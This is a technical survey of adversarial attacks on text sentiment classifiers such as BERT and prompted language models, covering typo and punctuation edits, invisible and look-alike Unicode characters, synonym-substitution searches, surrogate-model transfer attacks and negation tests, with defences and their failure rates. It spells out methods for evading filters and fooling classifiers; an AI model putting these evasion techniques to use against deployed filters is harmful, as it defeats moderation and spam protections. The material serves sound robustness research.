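BERT had a token for every piece of the edited sentences, but the pieces no longer carried the sentiment, as with "wondreful". In one attack on a classifier with a typo corrector, Charmer replaced the "a" in "charming" with a space, which left BERT with fragments such as "ch", "rm" and "ing". The label then depends on the rest of the sentence. An SST-2 sentence often has only one or two words that carry an opinion, which would explain why one or two edits are usually enough to change the label.

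Across all five datasets, Charmer's most common edits inserted punctuation marks and symbols, including brackets, full stops, commas, question marks, and percent and dollar signs, rather than creating ordinary misspellings. BERT's tokenizer always splits off punctuation as a separate token, so a full stop inside "charming" breaks the word just as a space does. A comma between two words leaves both whole, so if it flips the label, word fragments can't be the reason. The published counts show which character replaced which, but don't separate marks inside words from marks between them.

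A filter that removed stray punctuation would stop some of these edits, but it would also remove information, since reviewers use exclamation marks, sarcastic quotation marks and emoticons to show how they feel.

### Characters that readers can't see

Charmer used only characters that already occurred in the dataset. In *Bad Characters* (2021), Boucher and colleagues drew on the rest of Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, to change the stored text while leaving the displayed text the same. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), which tried such characters on GPT models that read source code, covers invisible characters, such as the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C), and look-alikes, also called homoglyphs, as well as two kinds that change how the text around them is displayed:

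- Reordering characters, such as U+202E, make the text after them display from right to left, so a word that appears as "wonderful" can be stored as "lufrednow".
- Deletion characters, such as the backspace (U+0008), can hide a neighbouring letter on the screen while it remains in the stored text.

*Fall of Giants* (2021) identified 24 characters suitable for the invisible kind of attack.

An attacker can also search over these edits. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) applied the *Bad Characters* method to a fact-checking system, using differential evolution, a search that keeps a pool of candidate edits and combines them to make better ones. The search tried to lower the score of the correct answer within a limited number of changes. It often changed names and main verbs, the words that mattered most to the claim. In a review, it would presumably change the adjectives.

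*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of spam filters, sent invisible and look-alike characters over SMS and its successor RCS. The characters arrived intact and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones.

*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular large language models recognise many look-alike characters and silently read them as the intended ones, but miss others that people read easily. For example, Gemini failed to recognise one variant of the digit 7. The characters were chosen by asking the models to identify them. A model that can't identify a character might still infer the word from context, so this test doesn't show how often such a character would flip a sentiment label.

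The obvious defence is Unicode normalisation, which rewrites different encodings of a character in one standard form. A common version, NFKC, also replaces stylistic variants with ordinary letters. It removes less than its name suggests:

| Trick | Example | Effect of NFKC | What else would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylistic variant | full-width "ｇｏｏｄ" | becomes "good" | nothing more needed |
| Look-alike from another script | Cyrillic "о" in "good" | none | a table that maps look-alikes to one letter |
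| Invisible character | zero-width space | none | deleting the character |
| Reordering | U+202E | none | restoring the displayed order, or rejecting the text |
| Deletion | backspace | none | carrying out the deletion, or rejecting the text |

Deleting a reordering character still leaves "lufrednow" in the text, so the attack may still work. Some models already do part of the cleaning. For instance, BERT's standard tokenizer deletes zero-width spaces before it splits the text, so inserting them has no effect.

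The Unicode Consortium publishes tables of look-alike characters, but using them to convert every Cyrillic look-alike into a Latin letter would garble Russian reviews. Removing invisible characters would also damage some text, because Persian spelling needs the zero-width non-joiner and many emoji need a similar character. A rule that flags words with mixed alphabets would probably cause fewer false alarms, since there is no obvious innocent reason to write "good" with one Cyrillic letter.

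### Spelling correction

Normalisation doesn't correct "wondreful", which consists of ordinary letters, but a spelling corrector might. When Li and colleagues ran attacked reviews through Microsoft's context-aware spelling checker, TextBugger's ASR on IMDB fell from 85.4% to 21.1% against fastText, a simple text classifier from Facebook. The checker repaired fewer than 10% of the word substitutions, because substitutes such as "silly" are correctly spelled. Li and colleagues suggest that attackers could respond by using more of these substitutions.

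Abad Rocamora and colleagues put two stronger defences in front of BERT and ran Charmer's search against the combined system. The first, a typo corrector proposed by Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), rewrites doubtful words before the classifier receives them. The second, the robust encoding of Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), groups words that typos could confuse and gives the classifier only the group, so most typos don't change the classifier's input. Even without an attack, both defences lowered accuracy on SST-2, from 92.43% for plain BERT to 88.53% with the corrector and 83.94% with the robust encoding.

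Earlier tests held the attacker to five rules. It could use only lower-case English letters, could edit each word only once, and could not change the first character of a word, its last character, or any word of fewer than four characters. The table shows Charmer's ASR with all five rules, with each rule dropped in turn, and with no rules.

| Rules on the attacker | ASR with typo corrector | ASR with robust encoding |
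|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| Short words allowed | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| Repeated edits to a word allowed | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| Last character allowed | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| First character allowed | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Other characters allowed | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| No rules | 100% | 100% |

With the robust encoding, dropping the rule about lower-case letters lowers accuracy under attack from about 83% to under 2%. Attacks on plain BERT succeeded 96.65% of the time even with all the rules in force, so the rules only protect a classifier that has a defence designed around them.

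The typo corrector goes wrong when a space splits a word, because it corrects the two fragments separately. It turned "a ch rming and often affecting journey" into "a cold running and often affecting journey", so the defence itself added "cold" to the review. In another sentence, the robust encoding turned "asto nding", from "astounding", into "also nothing".

The rules exist because people can read a jumbled word fairly easily if its first and last letters stay in place, and because a one-letter change to a short word can easily alter the meaning, as when "not" becomes "now". Abad Rocamora and colleagues reply that an attack on a sentence classifier is allowed to ruin a word as long as the sentence keeps its meaning. That seems right for "ch rming". An operator cannot make a real attacker follow the rules anyway, so the bottom row of the table is more realistic.

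### Training on attacked text

Another defence is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked texts with their correct labels. Li and colleagues added 2,000 attacked texts to the 25,000 reviews of the IMDB training set. TextBugger's success against the LSTM fell from 86.7% to 11.6%, and clean accuracy fell from 90.7% to 88.6%. But the paper defines the 11.6% as the share of adversarial samples that the retrained model misclassifies, which suggests that the attack didn't search again for the retrained model's own weaknesses.

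Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked their news classifier again after adversarial training, and HotFlip's success rate fell from 98.16% to 69.32%. Training on random typos barely helped, leaving the rate at 95.63%. The attack used in adversarial training was weaker than the test attack because it had to be fast. It made all its letter changes at once from a single gradient, while the test attack used the full beam search.

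Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2 with Charmer's one-edit attacks, from five random starting points, and compared this with training on TextGrad, a gradient-based attack that replaces words. The word-attack column gives TextFooler's attack success rate (ASR).

| Training | Clean accuracy | ASR, one character edit | ASR, word attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.43% | 64.02% | 95.16% |
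| On Charmer | 87.20% | 20.34% | 95.17% |
| On TextGrad | 80.94% | 67.34% | 71.36% |

Training BERT on Charmer's attacks raised its accuracy under a one-edit attack from 33% to 69%, but lowered its accuracy on unedited text by about five points. The one-edit attack still succeeded against the trained model 20.34% of the time. An attacker allowed more edits would succeed more often, since Charmer's success rate against ordinary BERT rose from 64.02% with one edit to 100% with up to 10. The training gave no protection against word attacks.

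The paper also concludes that training on word attacks makes a classifier weaker against character edits, but the evidence is thin. The attack success rate rose by 3.3 points, while the reported spread across the five training runs was 4.9 points. It is safer to conclude that training on word substitutions gave no protection against typos, and that even against word substitutions, TextFooler still succeeded on about seven sentences in ten.

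## Attack experiments with word substitutions

Attacks that replace whole words use much the same loop as attacks that misspell them, but the attacker tries a replacement on the classifier only if it meets certain constraints, such as being close in meaning to the original word. These constraints matter more here than for typos, because a reader can usually recover the original word from "wondreful" but cannot tell from "grandiose" that the reviewer wrote "superb".

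### One review, query by query

The table shows, step by step, an attack built like TextFooler on the review "Thin plot, superb cast, memorable ending". The margins, including the starting margin of 2.4, are invented.

| Query | Text sent to the classifier | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the original | 2.4 |
| 2 | without "Thin" | 3.1 |
| 3 | without "plot" | 2.5 |
| 4 | without "superb" | 0.9 |
| 5 | without "cast" | 2.2 |
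| 6 | without "memorable" | 1.3 |
| 7 | without "ending" | 2.1 |
| 8 | "superb" becomes "magnificent" | 2.2 |
| 9 | "superb" becomes "splendid" | 1.2 |
| 10 | "splendid" kept, "memorable" becomes "unforgettable" | 1.3 |
| 11 | "splendid" kept, "memorable" becomes "noteworthy" | 0.3 |
| 12 | "splendid" kept, "memorable" becomes "notable" | −0.2 |

The attack uses its first seven queries only to rank the words. Deleting "superb" lowers the positive score the most, so the attack replaces that word first and keeps the substitute, "splendid", even though the label is still positive. The second replacement changes the label to negative, although "Thin plot, splendid cast, notable ending" still sounds like a mildly favourable review.

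Suppose that "grandiose" would have lowered the margin to −0.3. A strict attack discards it before query 10 because it isn't really a synonym of "superb". A looser attack tries it and succeeds after 10 queries, with one changed word instead of two. The looser attack looks better on every usual measure, although it changes the review's description of the cast.

### Where the replacements come from

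Probability weighted word saliency (PWWS), an attack that Ren, Deng and colleagues published in 2019, takes its synonyms from the thesaurus WordNet. As Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) explain in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, PWWS chooses which words to replace by combining each word's importance with the classifier's probabilities. This helps when an important word has no synonym that would mislead the classifier.

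A thesaurus lists synonyms for every sense of a word, so a substitution drawn from it may not fit the sense used in the review. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example of "The restaurant service was poor", where an attack could carelessly replace "poor" with "broke".

TextFooler uses word vectors instead. For each word, it takes up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.7 and keeps those with the same part of speech. It then checks how similar the whole edited text is to the original. The vectors come from an embedding space that researchers adjusted to bring out synonyms, which reduces the risk of swapping "fast" for "slow". If several replacements flip the label, the attack picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original. The vectors don't account for the rest of the sentence, so a replacement may not fit. Jin and colleagues report that their attack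 replaced "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about a man who shows ransom money.

The third source is a masked language model, which has learned to fill in blanks. BERT is one before developers fine-tune it, so an attacker can use one copy of BERT to fool another. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives BERT the complete sentence and takes its most probable words at each position. Leaving the original word in place keeps the guesses closer to it, whereas a blank in "I like the cat" could just as well be "dog". It also means that a single pass through the model gives candidates for the whole review. BERT doesn't separate synonyms from antonyms, so when the task is sentiment, the attack removes antonyms with a dictionary.

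BAE blanks out the word and has a language model suggest replacements. Garg and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that for "the food was good" the model may suggest "bad", which also fits the sentence. They rely on two filters to reject such words: the replacement must have the same part of speech, and the edited text must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the original. "Bad" passes the first filter, and similarity scores are poor at detecting reversed sentiment, so some invalid edits probably get through. BAE can also insert a new word next to an important one, leaving all of the reviewer's words in place.

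### Accuracy losses on older classifiers

The table gives the original results against fine-tuned BERT models. MR contains single sentences from film reviews, averaging about 20 words each.

| Attack | Reviews | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| TextFooler | Yelp | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
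| TextFooler | IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| BERT-Attack | Yelp | 95.6% | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 |
| BERT-Attack | IMDB | 90.9% | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |

Classifiers without BERT's pretraining did even worse. TextFooler reduced an LSTM's accuracy on IMDB from 89.8% to 0.3% by changing about one word in 20.

Most of the drop in accuracy comes from the ranking step. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in MR sentences but chose the words at random, BERT's accuracy fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the full attack.

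BERT-Attack lowered accuracy slightly more than TextFooler while changing far fewer words, about 6 in an average Yelp review compared with about 20. BAE was less successful when it only replaced words. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's tests on IMDB, it lowered BERT's accuracy from 85% to 46%, while TextFooler lowered it to 32%. They explain that the BERT that suggests words and the BERT that classifies reviews started from the same parameters, so swapping words that are interchangeable for the first may change little inside the second. But BERT-Attack also uses BERT to attack BERT and succeeds far more often, so this can't be the main obstacle. When BAE both replaced words and inserted new ones beside them, accuracy fell to 16%.

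### Why some replacements read better

Garg and Ramakrishnan show what TextFooler and BAE did to the sentence "Our server was great and we had perfect service":

- TextFooler: "Our server was tremendous and we assumed faultless services"
- BAE, replacements only: "Our server was decent and we had outstanding service"

Each word TextFooler substitutes is close in meaning to the original, but "assumes" is not idiomatic when describing services in a restaurant. BAE's version is ordinary English because a masked language model proposes only words that are probable in that position. However, "decent" is much weaker praise than "great", so BAE's edit may preserve the original meaning less well than TextFooler's, even though it is more fluent.

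Enhos and colleagues ran all four attacks against the same BERT on IMDB reviews, which allows a fairer comparison than figures from separate papers.

| Attack | Source of replacements | ASR | Words changed | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | thesaurus | 97.39% | 7.35% | 20.57 |
| TextFooler | word vectors | 99.01% | 14.06% | 26.27 |
| BERT-Attack | masked language model | 99.58% | 4.23% | 15.40 |
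| BAE | masked language model | 55.31% | 3.01% | 19.83 |

BERT-Attack raised perplexity the least and TextFooler the most, but TextFooler also changed more than three times as many words. Per changed word, BERT-Attack raised perplexity about twice as much as TextFooler. This may be because BERT-Attack's search picks the candidate that most disrupts the classifier rather than the most probable one, and that candidate may well be among the odder words on the list. On these figures, the main advantage of using a masked language model is that the attack needs fewer substitutions.

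Some evidence suggests that context also improves the individual substitutions. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) reports an attack that changed 14% fewer words than TextFooler and made at least 30% fewer grammatical errors, so it made fewer errors per changed word. According to the paper, some of the attack's candidate replacements weren't synonyms of the original word.

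Enhos and colleagues also plotted perplexity against the classifier's confidence for 500 edited sentences. BERT labelled many high-perplexity sentences correctly and misclassified several fluent ones. The definitions of margin and perplexity allow this, but the perplexity came from a bigram model, which uses only pairs of neighbouring words. A better language model might separate the successful attacks more cleanly.

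### Looser constraints, higher success rates

Jin and colleagues tested their similarity check by removing it. BERT's accuracy under attack on MR fell from 11.5% to 6.2%, and the attack needed fewer queries and changed fewer words. But the edits were worse. In a phrase about "expressive" faces, the attack replaced "expressive" with "diction", whereas with the check it had chosen "affective".

Attack success rates from different papers are hard to compare because the experimental settings differ. TextFooler's success rate against BERT on IMDB works out at 85% in Jin and colleagues' experiments, but Enhos and colleagues measured 99.01%. They allowed replacement words with a similarity as low as 0.5, while the original attack required 0.7. They also fine-tuned BERT on only 1,000 reviews, while the IMDB training set has 25,000, so their classifier may have been weaker.

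The gap between BERT-Attack and BAE in the table above probably has a similar cause. Both attacks use a masked language model to generate substitute words, but BERT-Attack could change up to 40% of a review, while BAE restricted its edits with similarity and part-of-speech filters. An ASR of 55% under strict constraints may be more informative about a classifier than 99% under loose ones.

### A dictionary of substitutions that worked before

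These attacks use most of their queries to find which word to change and what to replace it with. Enhos and colleagues do this search in advance. They take the 200 most frequent content words in IMDB reviews, attack 100 reviews containing each word, and record every substitution that helps flip a label. They score a substitution higher the more damage it does and the more often it works, and lower if it changes the meaning. One dictionary holds substitutions that help flip labels from positive to negative, such as "brilliant" to "brainy", and a second holds those that help flip labels from negative to positive.

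To attack a new review, the program applies the highest-scoring substitutions that fit until the label flips, with a limit of 30. It then restores any original words that it didn't need to change. Against BERT, this attack had a success rate (ASR) of 99.70%, changed 5.35% of words and used an average of 27.49 queries. The earlier attack that used the fewest queries needed 39.26, and PWWS needed 1,439.

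These averages leave out preparation, which for the figure of 27.49 also included 2,000 practice attacks on the same classifier to continually adjust the scores. Without practice the average was 29.11, so about 57,000 extra queries saved fewer than two per review. The practice also raised the scores of substitutions that flipped labels, whether or not they preserved the meaning, and Enhos and colleagues acknowledge that some of these noticeably changed what the review said.

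Attackers can also prepare on a similar model instead of the target, which is more worrying for an operator. With a dictionary from such a model, the attack still reached 97.73% with no practice on the target and about 31 queries per review. A service that looks for streams of near-identical texts would have much less evidence of an attack.

### PivotAttack: searching with labels alone

All the attacks so far use the classifier's scores. *PivotAttack* uses only the label and is limited to 100 queries per text. It looks for a pivot set, a small group of words that, when left unchanged, nearly always preserves the label even if the rest of the text changes. In "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" alone wasn't enough to preserve the label, but keeping both "great" and "character" was.

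Testing every group of words would use up the queries, so the attack treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, which means dividing a limited number of tries among options with unknown rewards. It focuses its queries on the groups whose ranking is still uncertain. This stage can take up to 80 of the 100 queries. The attack then replaces the pivot words with neighbours from the same kind of word vectors that TextFooler uses.

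Searching for pivot words helped only a little. Against an LSTM on Yelp, the attack success rate was 16.8% with the pivot set and 13.7% with a random set. Ranking the words made a far larger difference when the attacker could see the classifier's scores, so 100 labels without scores may be too little information to locate the important words reliably.

The table compares long Yelp reviews with short SST-2 sentences. The language models, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, are both very small.

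| Model | ASR, Yelp | Words changed, Yelp | ASR, SST-2 | Words changed, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 9.7% | 1.0% | 30.6% | 6.4% |
| Gemma 3, prompted | 39.8% | 0.6% | 54.6% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5, prompted | 16.1% | 1.0% | 52.6% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 3.9% | 1.6% | 29.6% | 6.4% |

Fine-tuning made Qwen2.5 much harder to fool on both kinds of text. The prompted Gemma 3 had a clean accuracy of 61.0% on SST-2, not far above guessing, so many of its correct answers presumably had small margins.

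### SEP-Attack: searching on other models

An attacker can avoid almost all queries to the target by searching for edits on surrogates, which are other models that do the same task. But edits often exploit the quirks of one model. Jin and colleagues gave a convolutional network IMDB reviews that TextFooler had edited to fool BERT, and the network still classified 84.1% of them correctly.

*SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) searches for substitutions using several surrogate models at once, typically ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a convolutional network. The attack adds up the models' margins, weighting the models differently in each run to vary the edits. It first changes up to about 20% of the words, then undoes the least useful changes until no more than 15% of the words differ from the original. Finally, it picks 10 versions whose close variants also fool the surrogates, on the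 theory that such edits depend less on one exact wording. The attack succeeds if any of the 10 fools the target.

The targets included three prompted large language models, here on Yelp reviews:

| Target | Clean accuracy | ASR, older transfer attack | ASR, SEP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.2% | 9.1% | 65.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 93.6% | 16.8% | 72.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95.0% | 16.3% | 64.4% |

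The older attack runs TextFooler on a set of surrogate models and sends the edited text to the target. SEP-Attack's much higher success rates show that small, freely available classifiers can be used to find edits that fool a model thousands of times more expensive to train. But all three targets are now old, so the result is weak evidence about the models that companies would choose today.

The rates may also include invalid attacks. Fifteen percent of an average Yelp review is about 20 words, and Liu and colleagues report no check of meaning or fluency. In one of their IMDB examples, an "engaging" story became an "implicate" story, William Macy "exemplifies" a character instead of portraying him, and "good" performances became "adequate". The last change makes the review less positive, so a classifier would be right to lower its sentiment score in response. Counting an attack as successful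 when any of 10 versions works raises the rate further.

The final selection step seems to contribute very little. Against BERT on Yelp, the attack had an ASR of 93.0% in the main results and 92.7% without that step. The paper's table comparing versions of the attack lists 99.1% for the full version, but that contradicts the main results and matches their figure for IMDB, so it may be a copying error.

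### Are short sentences easier to attack?

PivotAttack did better on SST-2, which contains film-review sentences, than on the longer reviews in Yelp against all eight models in its tests. SEP-Attack did better on longer reviews. Against BERT, its attack success rate was 70.2% on MR, which also contains film-review sentences, 93.0% on Yelp and 99.1% on IMDB. Text length alone therefore can't explain either pattern.

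Comparing the number of edits resolves part of the conflict. PivotAttack changed about one word per text in both datasets, since 1% of a 133-word Yelp review and 6.4% of a 16-word SST-2 sentence each come to about one word. That was enough for 30.6% of SST-2 sentences but only 9.7% of Yelp reviews, which fits the idea that long reviews repeat their point. SEP-Attack limits its edits to a share of the text, so it can change only three words in a 20-word sentence but about 20 in a Yelp review. Li and colleagues conclude from BERT-Attack's results that classifiers judge long reviews by only a few words. Those words are a small share of the text, but the attack still had to change about six in a typical Yelp review.

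The query limit is the other likely reason. One hundred queries allow less than one per word in an average Yelp review, but about six per word in a 16-word sentence. TextFooler's results provide a rough test. With no limit on queries, its ASR against BERT works out at 87% on MR and 85% on IMDB. When Liu and colleagues allowed it only 100 queries, its ASR was 47.1% on MR and 7.1% on IMDB. The two papers trained their own classifiers, but such a large drop on long reviews is hard to explain without the query limit.

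More queries may not raise PivotAttack's ASR. On Yelp, it reached 15.2% with 300 queries, about the same as the 16.8% it reached with 100 against the LSTM, although the paper doesn't name the classifier in the 300-query test.

Length and a small budget also can't explain PivotAttack's results on Yahoo questions, which average 151 words. With the same 100 queries, it fooled BERT on 39.7% of the questions. The task has 10 topic labels, and BERT's clean accuracy was only 79.1%, so many questions probably started close to the boundary between two labels. Yelp reviews are mostly emphatic and should start far from it. Distance from the boundary may also explain some of the difference between Yelp and SST-2, but its effect can't be separated from that of repetition using PivotAttack's tables.

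### Undoing and randomising substitutions

The dictionary of Enhos and colleagues can also serve as a defence. The defender assumes someone has tampered with every review, looks for words that the dictionary lists as replacements, and changes them back. If several reversals are possible, the classifier labels each resulting version and the defender takes the majority label. If the vote is tied, the defender rejects the classifier's original answer.

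On attacked IMDB reviews, the dictionary-based defence gave BERT an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 97.4 against TextFooler and 88.4 against PWWS, with a clean accuracy of 91.9%. The TextFooler score overstates the defence's strength, since the dictionary came from a modified TextFooler. Both attacks also targeted the undefended classifier. An attacker who targeted the whole system could search for harmful words that the dictionary lacks.

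The defence reversed only 22.1% of the substitutions but still worked well, probably because search-based attacks stop as soon as the label flips. This leaves the margin just below zero, so undoing one of several substitutions can be enough to restore the original label.

For defense, the dictionary has to come from the model being defended. When Enhos and colleagues used BERT's dictionary to defend a convolutional network, accuracy on unedited reviews was 62.34%, compared with 90.46% with the network's own dictionary. BERT's dictionary still worked well for attacking the same network, with an ASR of up to 98.47%. The attacker checks each substitution with a query and can discard a bad one, while the defender applies reversals without knowing whether the review was attacked.

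Training on attacked texts helped much less. After Jin and colleagues added texts edited by TextFooler to the MR training data, BERT's accuracy under a fresh attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7%.

A defender can also use randomness, for example by swapping in random synonyms and taking a vote over several versions of the text, so that a carefully chosen word survives in only some of them. SHIELD, which Le, Park and Lee published in 2022, randomises the classifier instead, so its answers guide an attacker's search less reliably. In Liu and colleagues' tests on IMDB, SHIELD reduced TextBugger's ASR against BERT from 13.6% to 4.5%. SEP-Attack's ASR fell only from 99.1% to 97.9%, because the attack had already finished its search on the surrogates.

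## Tests with negation, back-translation and paraphrase

Inserting "not" usually changes a review's correct label, so a tester can't count every changed prediction as an error the way they can with typos and synonyms. Back-translations and paraphrases normally preserve the label, but exceptions are common enough that someone has to read the edited reviews.

### Three tests that use "not"

A tester can add a negation to "The acting is good" in three ways:

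| Test | Edited text | Correct label | The classifier is wrong if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing negation | The acting is not good. | negative | it keeps its answer |
| Equivalent negation | The acting is not bad at all. | positive | it changes its answer |
| Irrelevant negation | The acting is good, and the cinema was not full. | positive | it changes its answer |

A classifier that ignores the word "not" fails the first two tests and passes the third. One that treats every "not" as a sign of a bad review passes the first and fails the other two. Passing just one of these tests therefore doesn't show that a classifier handles negation correctly.

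### How correct answers become "successful attacks"

Suppose two classifiers each label 920 of 1,000 positive reviews correctly, and a tester then negates those 920, making them all negative. One classifier usually takes account of "not", while the other mostly ignores it.

| Classifier | Answers changed | ASR with the old label | ASR with the new label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes account of "not" | 828 | 90% | 10% |
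| Mostly ignores "not" | 46 | 5% | 95% |

With two labels, the two rates always add up to 100%, so using the old label reverses the ranking. The mistake is harder to spot in an average. If both classifiers also have an ASR of 20% on a typo test, averaging the two tests with the old label gives 55% for the better classifier and 12.5% for the worse one. With the new label, the averages are 15% and 57.5%.

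Flipping every label doesn't solve the problem either. One "not" in a 200-word rave may leave the review clearly positive, and a negated negative such as "was not terrible" may have no clear label. Someone has to read the edited reviews, or the tester has to write sentences whose labels are known in advance.

### CheckList: sentences written for the test

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a testing method that generates sentences from templates. For example, "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]" gives "I didn't love the food". CheckList has three types of test: simple sentences with known labels, edits that should not change the classifier's answer, and edits that should move the answer in a known direction.

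They tested the sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019, and got similar results in April 2020. They also tested BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, both fine-tuned on SST-2. The table gives the share of sentences each system got wrong.

| Example | Accepted answer | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | positive or neutral | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
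| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | positive or neutral | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | negative | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 74.0% | 30.2% |
| "This aircraft is not private." | neutral | 40.4% | 39.6% | 74.2% | 98.4% | 95.4% |

The first row is close to an equivalent negation, and the scoring is lenient because it also accepts "neutral". Google's service still failed on more than half of the sentences. In the next two rows, the negation is far from the word it cancels, and all three services failed almost every time.

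The last row is the closest CheckList comes to testing an irrelevant negation. The services rarely failed on similar neutral sentences without "not" (0% for Microsoft, 7.6% for Google and 4.8% for Amazon), so the negation alone seems to have moved many of their answers away from neutral. This doesn't show that one irrelevant "not" would outweigh the praise in a real review. BERT and RoBERTa had learned only two labels, so Ribeiro and colleagues counted their answers as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds. These models already failed on 94.6% and 81.8% of the sentences without "not", so the row shows little about how negation affects them.

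The fine-tuned models did much better on real sentences. About 18% of the SST-2 development sentences contain a negation, and BERT labelled 91.5% of these correctly and RoBERTa 93.9%, only about a point below their overall accuracy. Many of those sentences probably contain other words that indicate the sentiment, whereas a template often leaves the negation as the only clue. Ribeiro and colleagues also chose to publish tests with high failure rates. Their results are therefore more useful for finding phrasings an attacker could exploit than for estimating how often a classifier misreads ordinary reviews.

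Such phrasings would be hard to filter out, because about a quarter of sentences in English texts contain negation, according to *Thunder-NUBench* (2025), a benchmark for negation.

Ribeiro and colleagues invited the team behind Microsoft's sentiment analysis service to a five-hour session. Team members found bugs they hadn't known about, even though Microsoft already had its own negation benchmark. They also thought of negations that contain no negative word, such as "I wish it was good".

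### Contrast sets: real reviews with the sentiment reversed

Templates produce short, artificial sentences. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts edit real test examples by hand, keeping the edits as small as they could while changing the correct label. For IMDB, three people spent about 70 hours writing and checking the edits. In one review, "extremely tolerant" became "extremely amused" and "quite sick" became "quite happy", while a remark about a bad review in the newspaper stayed.

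A fine-tuned BERT labelled 93.8% of the original reviews correctly, but only 84.2% of the 488 edited ones. Members of the research team who hadn't written the edits did almost as well on the edited versions of a sample of reviews (93.9%) as on the originals (94.3%).

Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of pairs in which the model gets both versions right. BERT's consistency was 77.8%, so it made at least one mistake in about 22% of pairs. Its error rates on the original reviews (6.2%) and the edited ones (15.8%) also add up to 22%, so it must almost never have got both versions wrong. The correct labels in each pair are opposites, so getting only one wrong means giving both versions the same label. In more than a fifth of the pairs, then, BERT's label stayed the same when the sentiment changed.

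These are fixed edits, since the experts wrote them without looking at a model's answers. Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets are nearly the opposite of adversarial examples, which change the model's answer but not the correct label. A search for edits that BERT misclassifies would presumably lower its accuracy further. The experts' edits also included many changes other than negation, so the 84.2% doesn't measure how well BERT handles "not".

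### Classifiers that change their answer too easily or too rarely

In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) call an error fickle when the classifier changes its answer although the correct label has stayed the same, as with a synonym. They call an error obstinate when the classifier keeps its answer although the correct label has changed, as with a reversing negation. Most defences train a classifier against fickle errors only, and Chen and colleagues suspected that this makes obstinate errors more common.

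Tests of the idea used two tasks that compare a pair of sentences, not sentiment classification. In one, the model decides whether two questions have the same meaning. After an edit changed "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" to ask about "the sameness", BERT still judged, with 97.6% confidence, that it meant the same as a question about the difference.

In the other task, MNLI, BERT judges whether one sentence follows from another. The synonym attack could replace any number of words. The antonym attack could replace only one, and it succeeded if BERT's answer stayed the same. The table gives BERT's results with four kinds of training.

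| Training | Clean accuracy | ASR, synonyms | ASR, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.01% | 36.63% | 57.48% |
| A2T | 84.44% | 21.67% | 56.51% |
| SAFER | 83.81% | 10.61% | 63.33% |
| Balanced | 84.03% | 26.70% | 35.47% |

SAFER replaces words in the training texts with random synonyms. It cut the success of the synonym attack by more than two thirds but made antonym attacks succeed more often. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that the training teaches the model to ignore small differences, including those made by antonyms.

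The choice of synonyms may also have contributed, since they came from ordinary word vectors and some may have been antonyms. A2T, a more traditional form of adversarial training, improved resistance to synonym attacks without making antonym attacks more successful, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

Balanced training makes two extra versions of each training text, $x_s$ with synonyms and $x_a$ with an antonym. In its simpler form, it adds this penalty to the usual one for wrong answers:

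$$\alpha\, d(x,x_s)+\beta\max(0,\;c-d(x,x_a))$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The first term pulls the synonym version towards the original. The second pushes the antonym version away until it is at least $c$ from the original. Antonym attacks then succeeded far less often, though part of the gain may come from training on the same kind of edit. Protection against synonyms was weaker than with SAFER.

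Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an antonym doesn't always change the correct answer, so some of the predictions counted as obstinate errors were correct. The same trade-off seems likely in sentiment classification, where one antonym can reverse the sentiment of a short review, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

### Negation in models from 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent evidence concerns questions rather than reviews. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models a question and then its negated form, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" On questions they had first answered correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer to the negated form 52% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%, and six open models between 37% and 71%. Size seemed to help within the Gemma 3 family, where the rate fell from 61% for the smallest model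 to 37% for the largest.

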